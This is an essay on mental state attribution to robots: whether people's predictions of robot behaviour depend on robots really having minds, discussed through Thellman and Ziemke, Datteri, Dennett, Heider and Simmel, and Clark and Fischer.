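# Predicting Robots by Attributing Minds to Them, and Whether the Minds Must Be Real

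## Real minds, attributed minds and predicted behaviour

People predict one another's behaviour by supposing that other people see, believe and want things, and they do the same with robots. Researchers in human-robot interaction, the field that studies how people deal with robots, call this mental state attribution, which means treating something as having a particular belief, desire, perception or other mental state. *Mental State Attribution to Robots* (Thellman, de Graaf and Ziemke, 2022) reviewed 155 experiments and surveys on it. Whether a robot really has any of these states is a separate, older question in the philosophy of mind.

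Suppose a delivery robot is rolling towards a closed glass door with its customer on the other side, and its sensor does not detect glass. A bystander has a second or two to predict whether the robot will stop, so she reasons about it as she would about a person. She assumes that it wants to reach the customer and that, because it cannot see the door, it believes the way is clear. She predicts a collision, and she is right. Another bystander reasons the same way but assumes that the robot sees whatever people see. He concludes that it knows about the door and will stop, and he is wrong. Both bystanders attributed a mind to the robot, but their predictions differed because they made different assumptions about what it could see.

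The case adapts one from *The Intentional Stance Toward Robots* (Thellman and Ziemke, 2019), in which a person is on a busy street among three robots. One robot detects objects behind walls and vehicles, another cannot see through glass, and the third senses the world much as people do. Thellman and Ziemke suspect that people start from their own view of a scene and then correct it for the robot. If so, the bystander who got it wrong failed to make that correction.

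### Four questions about one robot

Thellman and Ziemke complain that researchers who write about the minds of robots tend to run four questions together:

- The reality question: do robots have minds?
- The belief question: do people think that robots have minds?
- The attribution question: what kinds of mental states do people ascribe to robots?
- The usefulness question: does attributing mental states to a robot help people predict it? (Thellman and Ziemke call this "the intentional stance question".)

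Knowing whether a robot's mind is real does little to help predict whether it will hit the glass door. A robot with a real mind will still hit the door if its sensor misses glass. Schellen and Wykowska (2019), in *Intentional Mindset Toward Robots*, say that social robots do not have beliefs and desires in the ordinary sense. They recognise that attributing these states may still be useful, since designers may program a robot to act as if it had them, and people who treat it accordingly may find the interaction more efficient and pleasant.

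In a small pilot survey reported in *Realist, Anti-realist, or Agnostic?*, Thellman, Bergsten and colleagues (2026) asked 66 Swedish-speaking adults which of three statements about today's robots best matched their view. Forty-seven (71.2%) chose the statement that robots lack genuine thoughts and intentions, 3 (4.5%) said that robots have them, and 16 (24.2%) said that they did not know. These answers don't settle whether robots have minds, since the majority could be wrong. The participants also weren't asked to make any predictions. Someone who denies that robots have thoughts might still say that a robot hasn't seen a glass door, and might predict on that basis that it will crash. Thellman and Ziemke see no difficulty in combining that denial with that way of predicting. Datteri (2025) does, because he thinks that attributing a state to a robot already involves a belief about whether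 the state is real.

The attribution question is about which states people ascribe, and how readily. According to the 2022 review, people attribute mental states least to computers, more to robots and most to humans, though self-reports and behavioural or brain data often disagree. Wording matters too. In experiments by Fiala, Arico and Nichols, cited by Thellman and Ziemke, respondents who had the choice preferred to say that a robot "identified" the location of a box rather than "knew" it. Even if we knew that people ascribe perception, belief and desire to delivery robots, we would not know whether they predict the robots correctly, since both bystanders ascribed states of those kinds and one of them predicted wrongly.

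Thellman and Ziemke use a thermostat and a chess computer to mark the two ends of a range in how useful it is to attribute a mind to a machine. A person may predict that a thermostat will turn up the heating in the morning because it wants the room at 73 degrees and knows that the temperature fell overnight. The prediction comes true, but the person could have made it just as well from a simple account of how thermostats work. The philosopher Daniel Dennett argued in 1971 that the only practical way to predict a chess computer's moves is to treat it as a player with beliefs and goals. Delivery robots may fall anywhere between the two, depending on the robot, the person and the setting, and Thellman and Ziemke found in 2019 that hardly anyone had measured where they fall. Even clear evidence that attributing minds to robots helps people predict them would not seem to settle whether those minds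 are real. A bystander who correctly predicts a robot's movement by assuming it believes the way is clear would be correct whether or not the robot had any beliefs.

### Folk psychology, theory of mind and the intentional stance

Some of the confusion arises because writers use several terms for everyday thinking about minds, often interchangeably. For example, the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Folk Psychology as a Theory* (1997) lists "the intentional stance" as another name for folk psychology. Thellman and Ziemke distinguish between the terms, following the psychologists Griffin and Baron-Cohen (2002).

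Folk psychology, in this usage, covers everything ordinary people believe about their own and others' minds, including views about beliefs, desires, pains, moods and character traits, and rules of thumb such as that tired people are irritable. The common belief that robots have no minds is also part of folk psychology. Theory of mind is narrower and, despite its name, is the ability to trace a particular individual's behaviour to the mental states one takes to be its causes. The intentional stance is a strategy that uses such ideas to predict what something will do by treating it as a rational agent with beliefs and desires. Dennett, who introduced the term, describes the stance as the craft of folk psychology, in contrast to the theory. The bystander at the glass door may believe, as a matter of folk psychology, that robots are mindless. She still uses her theory of mind to work out what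 this robot has failed to notice, and she takes the intentional stance when she predicts the crash.

The bystander could also have used one of two other stances that Dennett describes alongside the intentional stance, and which Schellen and Wykowska explain. In the physical stance, people predict from cause and effect, as when a ball rolls off the edge of a table. In the design stance, people assume that a system works as its makers intended, as an operator does when pressing a button on an industrial machine. An engineer who knows the delivery robot could use the design stance to predict the same crash as the bystander, without attributing a mind to the robot. She would reason that the sensor returns no reading, so the program does not brake.

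The intentional stance also requires the easily overlooked assumption that the robot acts sensibly on its beliefs and desires. Without it, one can't predict what the robot will do from "it wants to get through" and "it believes that the way is clear". Datteri (2026), in *The Attribution of Rationality to Robots*, therefore objects that the usual questionnaires, which ask people to choose between mentalistic and mechanical descriptions of a pictured robot, measure the attribution of mental states but not the rest of the stance.

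In the technical sense used here, a mental state is "intentional" if it is about something or directed at something. This property is called intentionality, a use of the term that goes back to the philosopher Franz Brentano in 1874. A belief that the way is clear is about the way, and a desire to reach the far side of the door is directed at the far side. Hopes, fears and hunches are also intentional states. Intentions in the everyday sense, such as an intention to turn left, are only one kind of intentional state, so a bystander who says that the robot hit the door by accident is still ascribing intentional states to it.

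Intentional states differ from felt experience, such as undirected anxiety or the way a pain feels. The word "mind" covers both, so Thellman and colleagues asked about "thoughts and intentions" instead in their 2026 survey. People seem to treat the two differently in robots, although the evidence conflicts on where they draw the line. Thellman and Ziemke report that Gray, Gray and Wegner (2007) found people willing to attribute memory, planning and thought to robots, but not fear, pain or pleasure. Sytsma and Machery (2010) instead found respondents less willing to attribute states that are pleasant or unpleasant for whoever has them, such as pain and anger, than neutral ones, such as seeing red or smelling a banana. The philosophical arguments about robots and prediction mainly concern intentional states. To foresee the collision, the bystander needs a view about what the robot believes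 and wants, but she needs no view about whether being the robot feels like anything.

### Where earlier studies ran the questions together

Thellman and Ziemke point to a passage in each of three earlier studies that, on their reading, confuses one question with another. They criticise each passage in a single sentence, and some of the criticisms are stronger than others.

Chaminade, Rosset and colleagues (2012), in *How do we think machines think?*, had young men play rock-paper-scissors in a brain scanner and analysed the scans of 18 of them. The players believed that their opponent was sometimes the experimenter, sometimes a small humanoid robot running an artificial intelligence built to win, and sometimes a computer that chose at random. The researchers had scripted every game, with the same wins and losses against each opponent. Two brain regions that earlier research had linked to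 thinking about other minds responded more strongly to the supposed human than to the random computer. Neither region responded significantly more strongly to the robot than to the random computer. Chaminade and colleagues concluded that the players did not take an intentional stance towards the robot.

Thellman and Ziemke object that this confuses the attribution question with the belief question, because the experimenters changed what players believed about their opponent and drew a conclusion about what players attributed to it. That is slightly unfair, since the scans were meant to supply independent evidence of attribution. But that evidence is thin, because a non-significant difference in 18 people is a poor basis for saying that something is absent. Abu-Akel, Apperly and colleagues (2020), in *Re-imaging the intentional stance*, later found a flaw in the usual human-against-computer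 design, which mixes up whether an opponent is artificial with whether it acts intentionally or follows a script. When they varied the two separately, opponents whom players perceived as intentional engaged the brain's network for thinking about minds, whether they were humans or computers. The 2012 experiment also could not have tested whether attribution is useful, because the scripted games were random and thinking about the robot's mind could not have helped anyone predict its next move.

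Wykowska, Kajopoulos and colleagues (2015) have been criticised for confusing attribution with reality in *Humans are Well Tuned to Detecting Agents Among Non-agents*. They wrote that it is very important to know whether an observed entity "is an agent with a mind", and gave the example of a driver who sees that the car behind her is signalling right. If a friend is driving it, the signal means the car will turn, and she looks for the exit. If she is towing the car and its wiring is broken, the blinking means nothing, and she learns to ignore it. But the example supports Thellman and Ziemke's position rather better, because the driver needs to know whether blinking goes with turning. If a driverless car always signalled before a turn, its signal would be as useful to her as her friend's, whether or not the car had a mind.

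The experiments support the same conclusion. Participants watched a robot's arms point left or right and judged whether a human or a program was controlling them. In one experiment, a person in another room triggered some of the movements. In the other, the researchers only modelled the timing on a human's. Participants beat chance in both, so they were detecting a human pattern of behaviour, which can occur even when no human is controlling the robot.

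Wiese, Wykowska and colleagues (2012), in *I See What You Mean*, showed people a photograph of a human or robot face whose eyes turned to one side, then a letter on the left or right. People respond faster to a letter when a face has just looked towards it. In the first experiment, this advantage was 14 milliseconds for the human face and 5 for the robot's. The researchers then used the same pictures but told some participants that a person controlled the robot's eyes and others that the human face belonged to a mannequin. The advantage was larger when people believed the gaze reflected human behaviour, whichever face they saw.

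Wiese and colleagues state that a person adopts the intentional stance after deciding whether the other agent is capable of having intentions. Thellman and Ziemke object that this confuses the usefulness question with the belief question. Wiese and colleagues were arguably making a different claim, about what prompts people to take the stance, and their result does suggest that beliefs about an agent influence attention. But they measured how quickly people responded to a letter, and nobody had to predict what the face would do next. Their data therefore do not show whether the bystander's opinion of robots makes her better or worse at foreseeing the crash.

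### The question left open

Thellman and Ziemke think that prediction depends on how people conceive of a robot's behaviour, not on whether the robot has a mind. If so, someone who only wants to know whether a robot will stop does not need to know whether its mind is real, but that question would remain open. In their closing paragraph, they allow that robots might lack real minds even though people attribute minds to them, and they write that "the jury is still out" on how far having a mind and being attributed one go together in robots. They cite the philosophers Dennett, Jerry Fodor and John Searle here without setting out what any of them argued. The philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel has since extended the dispute to newer machines, asking whether robots and large language models have beliefs.

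The three philosophers give incompatible answers. In 1971 Dennett said only that one can predict such systems by ascribing beliefs to them. He later held that anything whose behaviour people can reliably and extensively predict in this way really has beliefs, because there is nothing more to having them. Fodor held that the success of such predictions is evidence of inner states that represent the world and cause behaviour. On his view, the robot believes the way is clear only if it contains such a state. Searle held that a machine may have no beliefs even when people predict it well by speaking as if it did, because running a program does not by itself give a machine states that are about anything.

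## The claim that prediction depends only on the attributed mind

Thellman and Ziemke think that people can predict robots without settling the dispute between Dennett, Fodor and Searle. They allow that a discovery about the minds of robots might greatly change how people relate to robots, but they see no reason why it would change what people expect a robot to do next. They also think that people should be equally able to foresee the crash whether or not they believe that robots have minds.

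### Palm lines, triangles and Donald Duck

Thellman and Ziemke borrow an example from the psychologist Fritz Heider, whose 1958 book launched the study of how ordinary people explain behaviour. Heider wrote that if a man believes the lines in his palm foretell his future, anyone explaining some of his actions must take that belief into account. The belief influences what he does whether or not it is true. In *The Discovery of Common-Sense Psychology*, Reisenzein and Rudolph quote a more general remark from the same page, that psychologists must deal with common-sense psychology even if its principles turn out to be false.

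Heider was explaining how a believer in palmistry behaves, though, while Thellman and Ziemke need an example of successful prediction. A man who believes his palm shows he will live long may plan for a long life, but his belief doesn't make him more likely to have one. The example shows that people's conceptions shape what they predict, but it gives no reason to think that a false conception predicts well.

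In a closer example, Heider and Simmel (1944), in *An Experimental Study of Apparent Behavior*, showed undergraduate women a film of about two and a half minutes, made by moving cardboard cut-outs between exposures. A large triangle, a small triangle and a disc move in and around a rectangle, part of which opens like a door. They asked 34 of the women to write down what happened. One described the film almost entirely as geometry, though she called the large triangle "he" at one point. The other 33 saw living beings, nearly always people, and 19 of them told a connected story. In a typical one, two men fight over a woman, and the loser helps her escape from the room where the winner has cornered her. Heider and Simmel then ran the film backwards for 44 other women and asked them what kind of person each shape was. All but two saw human actions, but their stories varied much more.

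The women presumably didn't think that the cardboard had beliefs. Thellman and Ziemke cite this study and later ones as evidence that people's ability to predict from attributed mental states doesn't depend on whether the states are real or whether people believe they are. The 1944 experiment can't fully support this claim, because Heider and Simmel asked the women to interpret the film, never to predict what would come next, and wrote that they were not trying to find out whether responses were correct.

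They could have done so by stopping the film as the large triangle came out of the house. A viewer who took it for a bully would probably have predicted that it would go after the other two, and it does chase them twice around the house. Thellman and Ziemke need that result, which is plausible, but nobody obtained it in this experiment.

Their other example is Donald Duck, who angrily chases the chipmunks Chip and Dale because they are stealing his popcorn. Viewers explain the chase by his anger while knowing that he has no mental states, and they could surely also predict what he will do at the next theft. Their predictions succeed because Donald's movements fit a familiar pattern, whether that pattern came from an animator, a program or Donald's own anger. Someone might object that real minds are involved, because animators draw Donald acting as an angry duck would, but this helps Thellman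 and Ziemke's case by showing that the pattern doesn't have to come from Donald's own mind.

Thellman and Ziemke are more careful when they discuss belief on its own. They say they know of no evidence that people's views about whether mental states are real affect their ability to predict the behaviour of robots, cartoon characters, thermostats or other people. Datteri (2024), in *Folk-ontological stances toward robots and psychological human likeness*, the preprint of his 2025 article, points out that they report a lack of evidence and do not argue that there is no effect. He adds that this lack is a good reason to check. So few experiments with robots had measured predictions by then that an effect of belief on prediction was unlikely to have been found.

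Dennett remarked in 1971 that calling the ascribed states "beliefs" or something more guarded makes no difference to the "nature of the calculation". The closest Thellman and Ziemke come to direct evidence for this is a 2001 meta-analysis by Wellman, Cross and Watson. It covered tests in which children must work out what a character with a mistaken belief will do. Children did about equally well whether the experimenter asked where the character thinks an object is or where the character will look for it. But the experimenters varied only the wording of the question, not whether the children thought the character's mind was real, so the finding is only indirect evidence on whether that belief affects prediction.

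### What a correct prediction depends on

The success of a prediction might depend on whether the predictor believes the robot's mind is real, whether the robot has a mind, or how the robot behaves. Thellman and Ziemke deny that it depends on the first two, but they have no reason to deny that it depends on behaviour. A prediction comes true only if the robot does what the person predicted, just as palm reading fails because the palm-reader's future does not go the way his palm suggests.

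The glass-door case illustrates the difference. Suppose the delivery robot approaches 20 doorways in a day, of which 12 are open and eight are closed by glass doors. Its sensor does not detect glass, so the robot keeps moving every time. At each doorway, three people predict whether it will stop, each relying on a different assumption.

| What the person assumes | Prediction at the 12 open doorways | Prediction at the 8 glass doors | Correct out of 20 |
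|---|---|---|---|
| The robot believes that the way is clear | Rolls on | Rolls on | 20 |
| The robot sees whatever people see | Rolls on | Stops | 12 |
| The sensor gets no reading from glass, so the program does not brake | Rolls on | Rolls on | 20 |

If two people both assume that the robot believes the way is clear, both predict that it will roll on and both score 20, even if one is convinced that it has a real mind and the other thinks it has none. If both instead assume that it has human sight, both score 12. Their views on whether the mind is real don't affect their scores as long as they attribute the same mind to the robot. The scores also wouldn't change if the robot acquired a mind but kept rolling through doorways as before.

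A change in the robot's behaviour does alter the scores. If an engineer fits a sensor that detects glass, the robot stops at the eight glass doors. Without either changing their assumptions, the person who assumes human sight now scores 20, and anyone who assumes that the robot believes every doorway is clear scores 12.

Everyone gets the 12 open doorways right, so they don't help the comparison. Thellman and Ziemke quote a similar point from the psychologists Frith and Frith, who wrote in 1999 that when a belief is true, it is hard to tell whether someone's action follows from the belief or from the facts. Only the glass doors distinguish a person who has worked out what the robot fails to detect from one who has simply looked at the doorway. Even a perfect score on the glass doors doesn't show that attributing a mind was necessary, since the person who thought only about the sensor did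 just as well.

### The claim as a formula

One can write the independence claim as an equation between two probabilities:

P(S | M, B, R) = P(S | M, B)

- S is success, meaning that the person's prediction comes true.
- M is the attributed mind, meaning the mental states that the person ascribes to the robot.
- B is the robot's behavioural dispositions, meaning what it would do in every situation it could meet, whatever its internal construction.
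- R is the facts about the robot's mind, meaning whether it really has mental states and which ones.

The vertical bar means "given". The left side is the probability that the prediction comes true given the attributed mind, the robot's dispositions and the facts about its real mind. The right side leaves out the facts about its real mind, and the probability is the same. In the invented case, a person who assumes the robot believes the way is clear has a probability of 20/20, or 1, of being right at a doorway picked at random from the day. A person who assumes the robot has human sight has a probability of 12/20, or 0.6. Both probabilities stay the same whatever the truth about the robot's mind.

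Put like this, the claim is close to a truism. The attributed mind determines what the person predicts, the robot's dispositions determine what it does, and the prediction succeeds if the two agree. Whether the robot really has a mind is then irrelevant, but only to someone who already knows its dispositions, which a bystander on the street does not.

Another invented case shows why that matters. Ten robots have each hit a glass door once. Five have real minds, and four of those will stop at the door next time. The other five have no minds, and one of them will stop. A person attributes to all ten the belief that there is a door in the way, and predicts that each will stop. She is right about four of the robots with minds and one of those without, or half of the ten. If someone told her which robots had minds, she would know which of her predictions were more likely to be right. But if she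 already knew which robots would stop, learning which had minds would not improve her predictions.

The equation therefore holds even where knowing about a robot's mind would help people predict its behavior, as it could if robots with minds behaved differently from robots without them. Thellman and Ziemke think such knowledge would not affect people's predictions. They may well be right about today's robots, but the equation does not establish this further claim about robots and people.

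### What the attributed mind has to contain

An observer who takes the intentional stance assumes that the robot acts sensibly, but Datteri argues in his 2026 paper on rationality that other assumptions could replace this one. His example is a robot vacuum cleaner whose battery light has just come on. An observer attributes to it the beliefs that its battery is low and that its docking station is in the kitchen, and the desire to recharge. He writes that these attributions are "idle for prediction purposes" until the observer also assumes something about how beliefs and desires lead to movement.

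Suppose an observer attributes to a robot the desire to recharge and the belief that its docking station is in the kitchen. If she takes the intentional stance, she expects the robot to head for the kitchen, because that is the most rational thing to do. But she could without contradiction assume that it will do the least rational thing, and expect it to head elsewhere. Or she could leave rationality out and assume only that whenever the robot wants to recharge and believes the docking station is in a certain room, it turns towards that room.

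Such regularities don't have to be sensible. Suppose the robot believes that today is Friday, and that if today is Friday then it is laundry day. An observer may assume that it will conclude that it is laundry day. She may also assume that, on other occasions, it will infer "today is Friday" from "it is laundry day" and the same conditional. That inference is a fallacy, but she can use her assumption to predict what the robot will come to believe, even if she doesn't know it is a fallacy. Datteri thinks ordinary people may well treat robots this way, as machines whose beliefs and desires interact mechanically. He calls this a "mentalistic design stance" and considers it an open empirical question how common it is.

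Two observers may therefore agree about everything the vacuum cleaner believes and wants and still disagree about what it will do. If one expects it to act rationally and the other expects it to turn towards the docking station, both will predict that it goes to the kitchen. If the second observer also assumes that it makes a full turn and stops under certain conditions, their predictions will sometimes differ. Even two observers who assume rationality may make different predictions, because Dennett refuses to define it ("What then do I say rationality is? I don't say", quoted by Datteri).

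An observer can also easily protect the assumption of rationality after the fact. If the vacuum cleaner drives away from the kitchen, she can attribute to it the belief that there is a more powerful docking station in the dining room, and its behaviour looks rational again. But she attributed that belief only after seeing the behaviour, so she has explained it without predicting it.

For the delivery robot, then, M has to include what the robot wants, what it detects at each doorway, what it therefore believes about the doorway, and how it acts on those wants and beliefs. A mistake about how it acts can ruin the prediction. If the engineers had programmed the robot to stop at every doorway, even when the way was clear, a bystander who assumed that it would act on its belief that the way was clear would score 0 out of 20.

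In 2019, Marchesi and colleagues published the most developed of the questionnaires that Datteri criticises. It has 34 scenarios, each with three photographs of a humanoid robot called iCub. In one scenario, iCub leans towards the cards of a distracted opponent. Participants move a slider between two descriptions. In one, iCub was trying to cheat, and in the other, it was briefly off balance. A participant who chooses cheating has not told the researchers what she expects iCub to do in the next hand. She might expect it to wait until its opponent looks away again, but only if she thinks it pursues its aims sensibly.

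Datteri describes one way to test for this, an experiment in which Gergely and colleagues (1995) repeatedly showed 12-month-old infants a ball that curved around an obstacle to reach its destination. Other infants saw the ball take the same path, but with the obstacle behind the ball, where it blocked nothing. The researchers then removed the obstacle. Infants who had seen the ball go around the obstacle were more surprised when it repeated its curve than when it went straight, even though the straight path was new to them. They seem to have expected the ball to take the shortest route available. Taking the shortest route is a narrow kind of rationality, and Datteri leaves open whether researchers can adapt the method to robots.

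In *Robot Mindreading and the Problem of Trust*, Páez (2020) objects to applying the intentional stance to robots wholesale. Like Datteri, he argues that nobody has given "rational" a firm enough meaning, and he adds that people often predict one another without assuming rationality. For example, when someone does something he knows is bad for him, people attribute to him a desire that fits no rational pattern. Anyone who knows the common biases can also predict the mistakes most people will make in a simple probability problem.

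A defender of the stance could reply that engineers design robots to be rational. Páez answers that current systems combine deep learning components that can depart from any standard of rationality and that inherit their trainers' biases. He adds that some robots can deceive. The point about deception is weak, because a robot that deceives someone to get what it wants is acting rationally on its desires. Páez says only that deception would fall outside a definition of rationality with an ethical component. The point about bias is better, because a bystander may work out what a robot ought to believe about the scene in front of it and be wrong about what it actually believes because of a quirk in its training. But once she knows about the quirk, she can attribute the odd belief and still assume that the robot will act on it.

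Páez concludes that researchers should study particular robots, with particular purposes and users, rather than try to fit one general theory of human mindreading to all of them. This is compatible with the independence claim, which does not specify how people arrive at the mental states they attribute. But it makes it less likely that one method of choosing those states will work for both a vacuum cleaner and a driverless car. Páez also doubts that people take the intentional stance toward robots at all, which Thellman and Ziemke consider beyond dispute. In 2020 he judged the evidence from self-reports and brain scans too thin to settle the question. If his doubt is justified, the equation may describe a way of predicting robots that few people use.

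### How reality and belief could still matter

The equation has content only if we can hold a robot's behavioural dispositions fixed while varying whether it has a mind. Philosophers dispute whether that is possible. If Dennett's later view is right, two robots with all the same dispositions can't differ in what they believe, so R adds nothing to B because B already settles R. Fodor and Searle think that two such robots could differ, though for different reasons. All three could accept the equation, so it can't help anyone choose between their views.

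The equation also doesn't show that real mental states have no effect on behavior. Most people would say that a woman who walks into a glass door does so because she believes the way is clear, yet the equation applies to her just as it does to the robot. Someone who already knows that she will walk on learns nothing more about the outcome from hearing that her belief is real, even if the belief is what makes her walk on. If robots have real beliefs, those beliefs might likewise cause their behavior.

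Believing that a robot's mind is real could affect prediction by changing M, the mind attributed to it. Someone who believes this may credit the robot with more mental states, or more human ones, than someone who doesn't. Wykowska (2020), in *Social Robots to Test Flexibility of Human Social Cognition*, reports that when Levin and colleagues compared people's ascriptions to humans and machines in open-ended scenarios, people ascribed intentions significantly more often to the humans. This is suggestive at best, since humans and machines differ in many ways besides whether people think their minds are real. Belief may also sometimes make little difference. According to *Neural dynamics of mental state attribution to social robot faces*, people may intuitively treat robots as having minds even though they often say that robots are programmed machines.

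Suppose, in a last example with invented numbers, that belief did change M. Half of the people who believe in the robot's mind infer that it must see as they do, while only a tenth of the people who deny it a mind assume this. Everyone else assumes that the robot believes the way is clear. The believers then average 16 out of 20 and the deniers 19.2. A researcher who compared the two groups would find that belief makes people worse at predicting the robot, but would find no difference between believers and deniers who made the same attribution.

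To isolate the effect of belief, one would need two people who attribute exactly the same mental states to a robot and disagree only about whether those states are real. Datteri states the independence claim in terms of such a pair, but his view of attribution leads him to doubt that one could exist.

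## Whether people can attribute a mind without believing in it

Thellman and Ziemke hold that the bystander at the glass door can attribute to the robot the belief that the way is clear without taking any view on whether it really believes this. In his 2025 article, Datteri argues that this is hard to make sense of once we ask what makes it true that someone has attributed a mental state to a robot. He thinks researchers in human-robot interaction seldom ask this question.

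### Datteri's argument

Suppose that John attributes to a robot the belief that an object is a toy horse. Datteri considers several candidates for the fact that makes this so. One is the capacity to reflect on one's own and other people's mental states, which is how Brüne and colleagues define mental state attribution. But John would have the same capacity if he thought that the robot took the object for a toy zebra. He also keeps the capacity from day to day, while he may change his mind about the robot within a minute.

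Researchers often judge whether people attribute a mind from what they say or which sentence they tick on a questionnaire. But John can attribute the belief without saying anything. If attributing were the same as saying, he would attribute the belief only while he was talking. Datteri also rejects reaction times and other non-verbal behaviour, because no particular behaviour has to accompany an attribution.

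Datteri gives more attention to the idea that John attributes a state to the robot by treating it as if it had that state. If John runs away, an onlooker may say that he is treating the robot as if it wanted to kill him. Datteri replies that the onlooker is explaining John's behaviour by attributing to John the belief that the robot wants to kill him. John could also attribute that desire to the robot while standing silent and still.

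Datteri therefore defines attribution in terms of belief. A person attributes a state to a robot if and only if the person believes the robot is in that state. The same applies to non-mental properties, so John attributes a transistor to the robot if he believes there is one inside it.

An ontological commitment is a view on whether something exists, and Datteri thinks that this is a matter of belief too. Someone who is committed to the reality of the robot's belief believes that the robot has it, and adding "really" or "genuinely" changes nothing. Attributing a belief to the robot is therefore the same as being committed to that belief's reality. John can *say* that the robot believes something without meaning it literally, but Datteri cannot see what it would be for John to *believe* it non-literally.

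If he is right, the belief question (do people think that robots have minds?) can't be clearly separated from the attribution question (what kinds of mental states do people ascribe to them?), because anyone who attributes a belief to a robot also believes that the robot has a mind. The two questions still differ slightly, since someone could believe that robots have minds and have no idea what a particular robot is thinking. But testing the independence claim requires two people who attribute the same belief to a robot and disagree about whether that belief is real. No such pair could exist, because both people would believe that the robot had the belief.

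### Six people who say the same thing

People who think robots are mindless still talk about what robots believe, and Datteri's taxonomy sets out what they might mean. Six people might watch a small humanoid robot look at a piece of fruit and each say, "The robot believes this is an apple."

- The realist believes that the robot has this belief and means the sentence literally.
- The eliminativist believes that the robot does not have it. She may say the sentence anyway, perhaps because she wants a third person to think so.
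- The reductionist does not believe that the robot has the belief, but he thinks that something non-mental about the robot makes the sentence reasonable. He is an engineer, and he supposes that the robot's object detector has just returned "apple" rather than "banana".
- The fictionalist is making up a story with a child in which the robot is their friend. She believes only that the robot takes the fruit for an apple in the story, as one may believe that Sherlock Holmes lives in Baker Street in Conan Doyle's stories.
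- The agnostic has no belief either way about whether the robot believes this.
- The instrumentalist decides to assume that the robot has the belief, because the assumption helps him explain or predict what it does.

Some of these positions can be held together. The engineer may well be an eliminativist too, and the agnostic probably needs to be an instrumentalist to have a reason for talking this way. An instrumentalist could even be a realist. But on Datteri's definition, someone attributes a belief to the robot only if they think the robot has it, regardless of what they say.

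Datteri thinks it implausible that the women who watched Heider and Simmel's film believed the shapes had mental states, and more likely that they believed the shapes had them only in a story. If that is right, and attributing a mental state requires believing in it, then the women attributed none to the shapes, even though Thellman and Ziemke cite the film as a standard example of people doing so.

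### Believing and assuming

The instrumentalist matters most for prediction, since he uses the robot's supposed beliefs without claiming that they exist. Datteri denies that the instrumentalist attributes anything, relying on philosophers' distinction between believing a proposition and accepting it. People do not choose their beliefs, but they can choose to accept a proposition, which means treating it as true for some purpose. For example, a mathematician may accept a premise to see what follows from it.

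Datteri also gives the example of a man who sees a dog in his living room. His doctor and his best friend tell him that he is hallucinating, and he remembers how much he drank the day before. He can't help believing that the dog is there, but he accepts that it isn't and goes to hospital.

An agnostic instrumentalist has no belief about the robot's mind. He has only decided to assume that the robot believes the fruit is an apple. If deciding to assume this made him believe it, he would no longer be agnostic. Datteri concludes that the instrumentalist has not attributed a mind to the robot.

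The conclusion follows from the definition, but it gives no separate reason to adopt the definition. Someone could instead say that a person attributes a state to a robot when she explains or predicts what the robot does by assuming that it has that state, whether or not she believes the assumption. Datteri's objections to the other candidates don't apply to this one. John can stand silent and still while assuming that the robot takes the object for a toy horse and not a toy zebra, and he can drop the assumption a minute later.

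Datteri comes close to this option in a footnote, where he considers whether attributing a state might consist in adopting a strategy for prediction. He sets the idea aside because he would then have to explain what makes it true that someone has adopted a strategy, which he thinks is no easier. But he describes instrumentalism as a more or less conscious decision to assume certain things about the robot, which suggests an answer. He also uses "attributing" more loosely in his paper on rationality, where he writes that, in Dennett's framework, attributing beliefs to a system "does not mean believing that the system actually possesses them".

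### Robots as puppets

Clark, a psychologist, and Fischer, who studies how people talk to machines, offer another way to attribute a mind without believing in it. In *Social robots as depictions of social agents* (2023), they try to explain why people talk to social robots as if they were people or pets while knowing that they are machines. They argue that people treat such a robot as a depiction of an agent, as they do a hand puppet or a ventriloquist's dummy. A person looking at Kermit can think about the cloth, the puppet as a likeness of a frog, or the talking frog himself. With a robot, people likewise perceive the machinery, see it as depicting a character, and pretend to be dealing with that character.

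Clark and Fischer describe a wheeled robot called Smooth that offered water, in English, to three Danish adults. When it said "Cheers!", a woman they call Beth lifted her glass and replied "Cheers", although the robot had no arms to raise a glass. Moments later, she tilted her head towards her companions and spoke to them in Danish, which would have been very rude in front of a person. One of the companions had already walked around the robot to see what it was carrying. On Clark and Fischer's account, Beth was joining in a pretence when she returned the toast and stepped out of it when she spoke Danish.

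In *Social Robots and the Intentional Stance*, their comment on Clark and Fischer's account, Veit and Browning (2022) were surprised that it did not mention Dennett. They suggest that Beth switched from the intentional stance to the design stance. They regard the stances as temporary ways of dealing with a robot that people choose to suit their goals, not as strong commitments about what the robot is. They present this as an addition to Clark and Fischer's account rather than a rival to it.

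Beth's switch is a problem for anyone who thinks both that she attributed a wish to the robot and that attributing a wish means believing the robot has it. She would have had to believe that Smooth wanted to toast her and then stop believing it seconds later, without having learned anything new about the robot. It is more natural to say that she stopped playing along while her opinion of robots stayed the same. Datteri could agree, since he classes Clark and Fischer's theory as a form of fictionalism. He could say that Beth never attributed a wish to the robot. But one short conversation can't show what she believed, and nobody asked her to predict anything.

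Malle and Zhao (2023) point out that Clark and Fischer sometimes claim that robots are mere depictions and sometimes that people think of them as depictions. Only the claim about people bears on whether Beth could toast a robot without believing in its mind, since people could treat a robot as a puppet even if it had a mind, or believe in the mind of a robot that was only a puppet.

Pretending that a robot has a mind helps people predict it only if their story, like any other attribution, fits what the robot detects and does. Clark and Fischer say that people match parts of the robot to parts of the character, so that when the robot rolls forward, the character moves forward too. But someone watching from the street may be unable to tell what the robot's sensor misses.

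### Fictionalism about every mind

Some philosophers extend the idea of a useful story to all talk about minds, including human minds. In *Mental Fictionalism*, first written in 2007, Wallace proposes reading "Joe believes there is beer in the fridge" as "In the fiction, Joe believes there is beer in the fridge", where the fiction is folk psychology. This would suit someone who doubts that beliefs exist but can't give up talking about them. Fictionalists disagree about whether people already speak this way (which Wallace calls the hermeneutic version) or only ought to (the revolutionary version). Only the hermeneutic version could explain what the bystander is doing now.

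*What we talk about when we talk about mental states* (Drayson, 2021) explains how people could talk about mental states without committing themselves to the existence of those states. Ordinarily, a sentence about the world is true or false, and people who accept it believe it is true. A fictionalist agrees that the sentence is true or false but denies that accepting it means believing it. When Drayson tells her niece, "Your giraffe is on my spaceship", neither of them thinks that there is a giraffe.

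Wallace recognises that a fictionalist about all minds takes a risk by relying on acceptance, because acceptance is itself a mental state. If all mental states belong to a fiction, so does people's acceptance of the fiction. Someone who is a fictionalist only about robots does not face this problem, because the person doing the pretending has a real mind.

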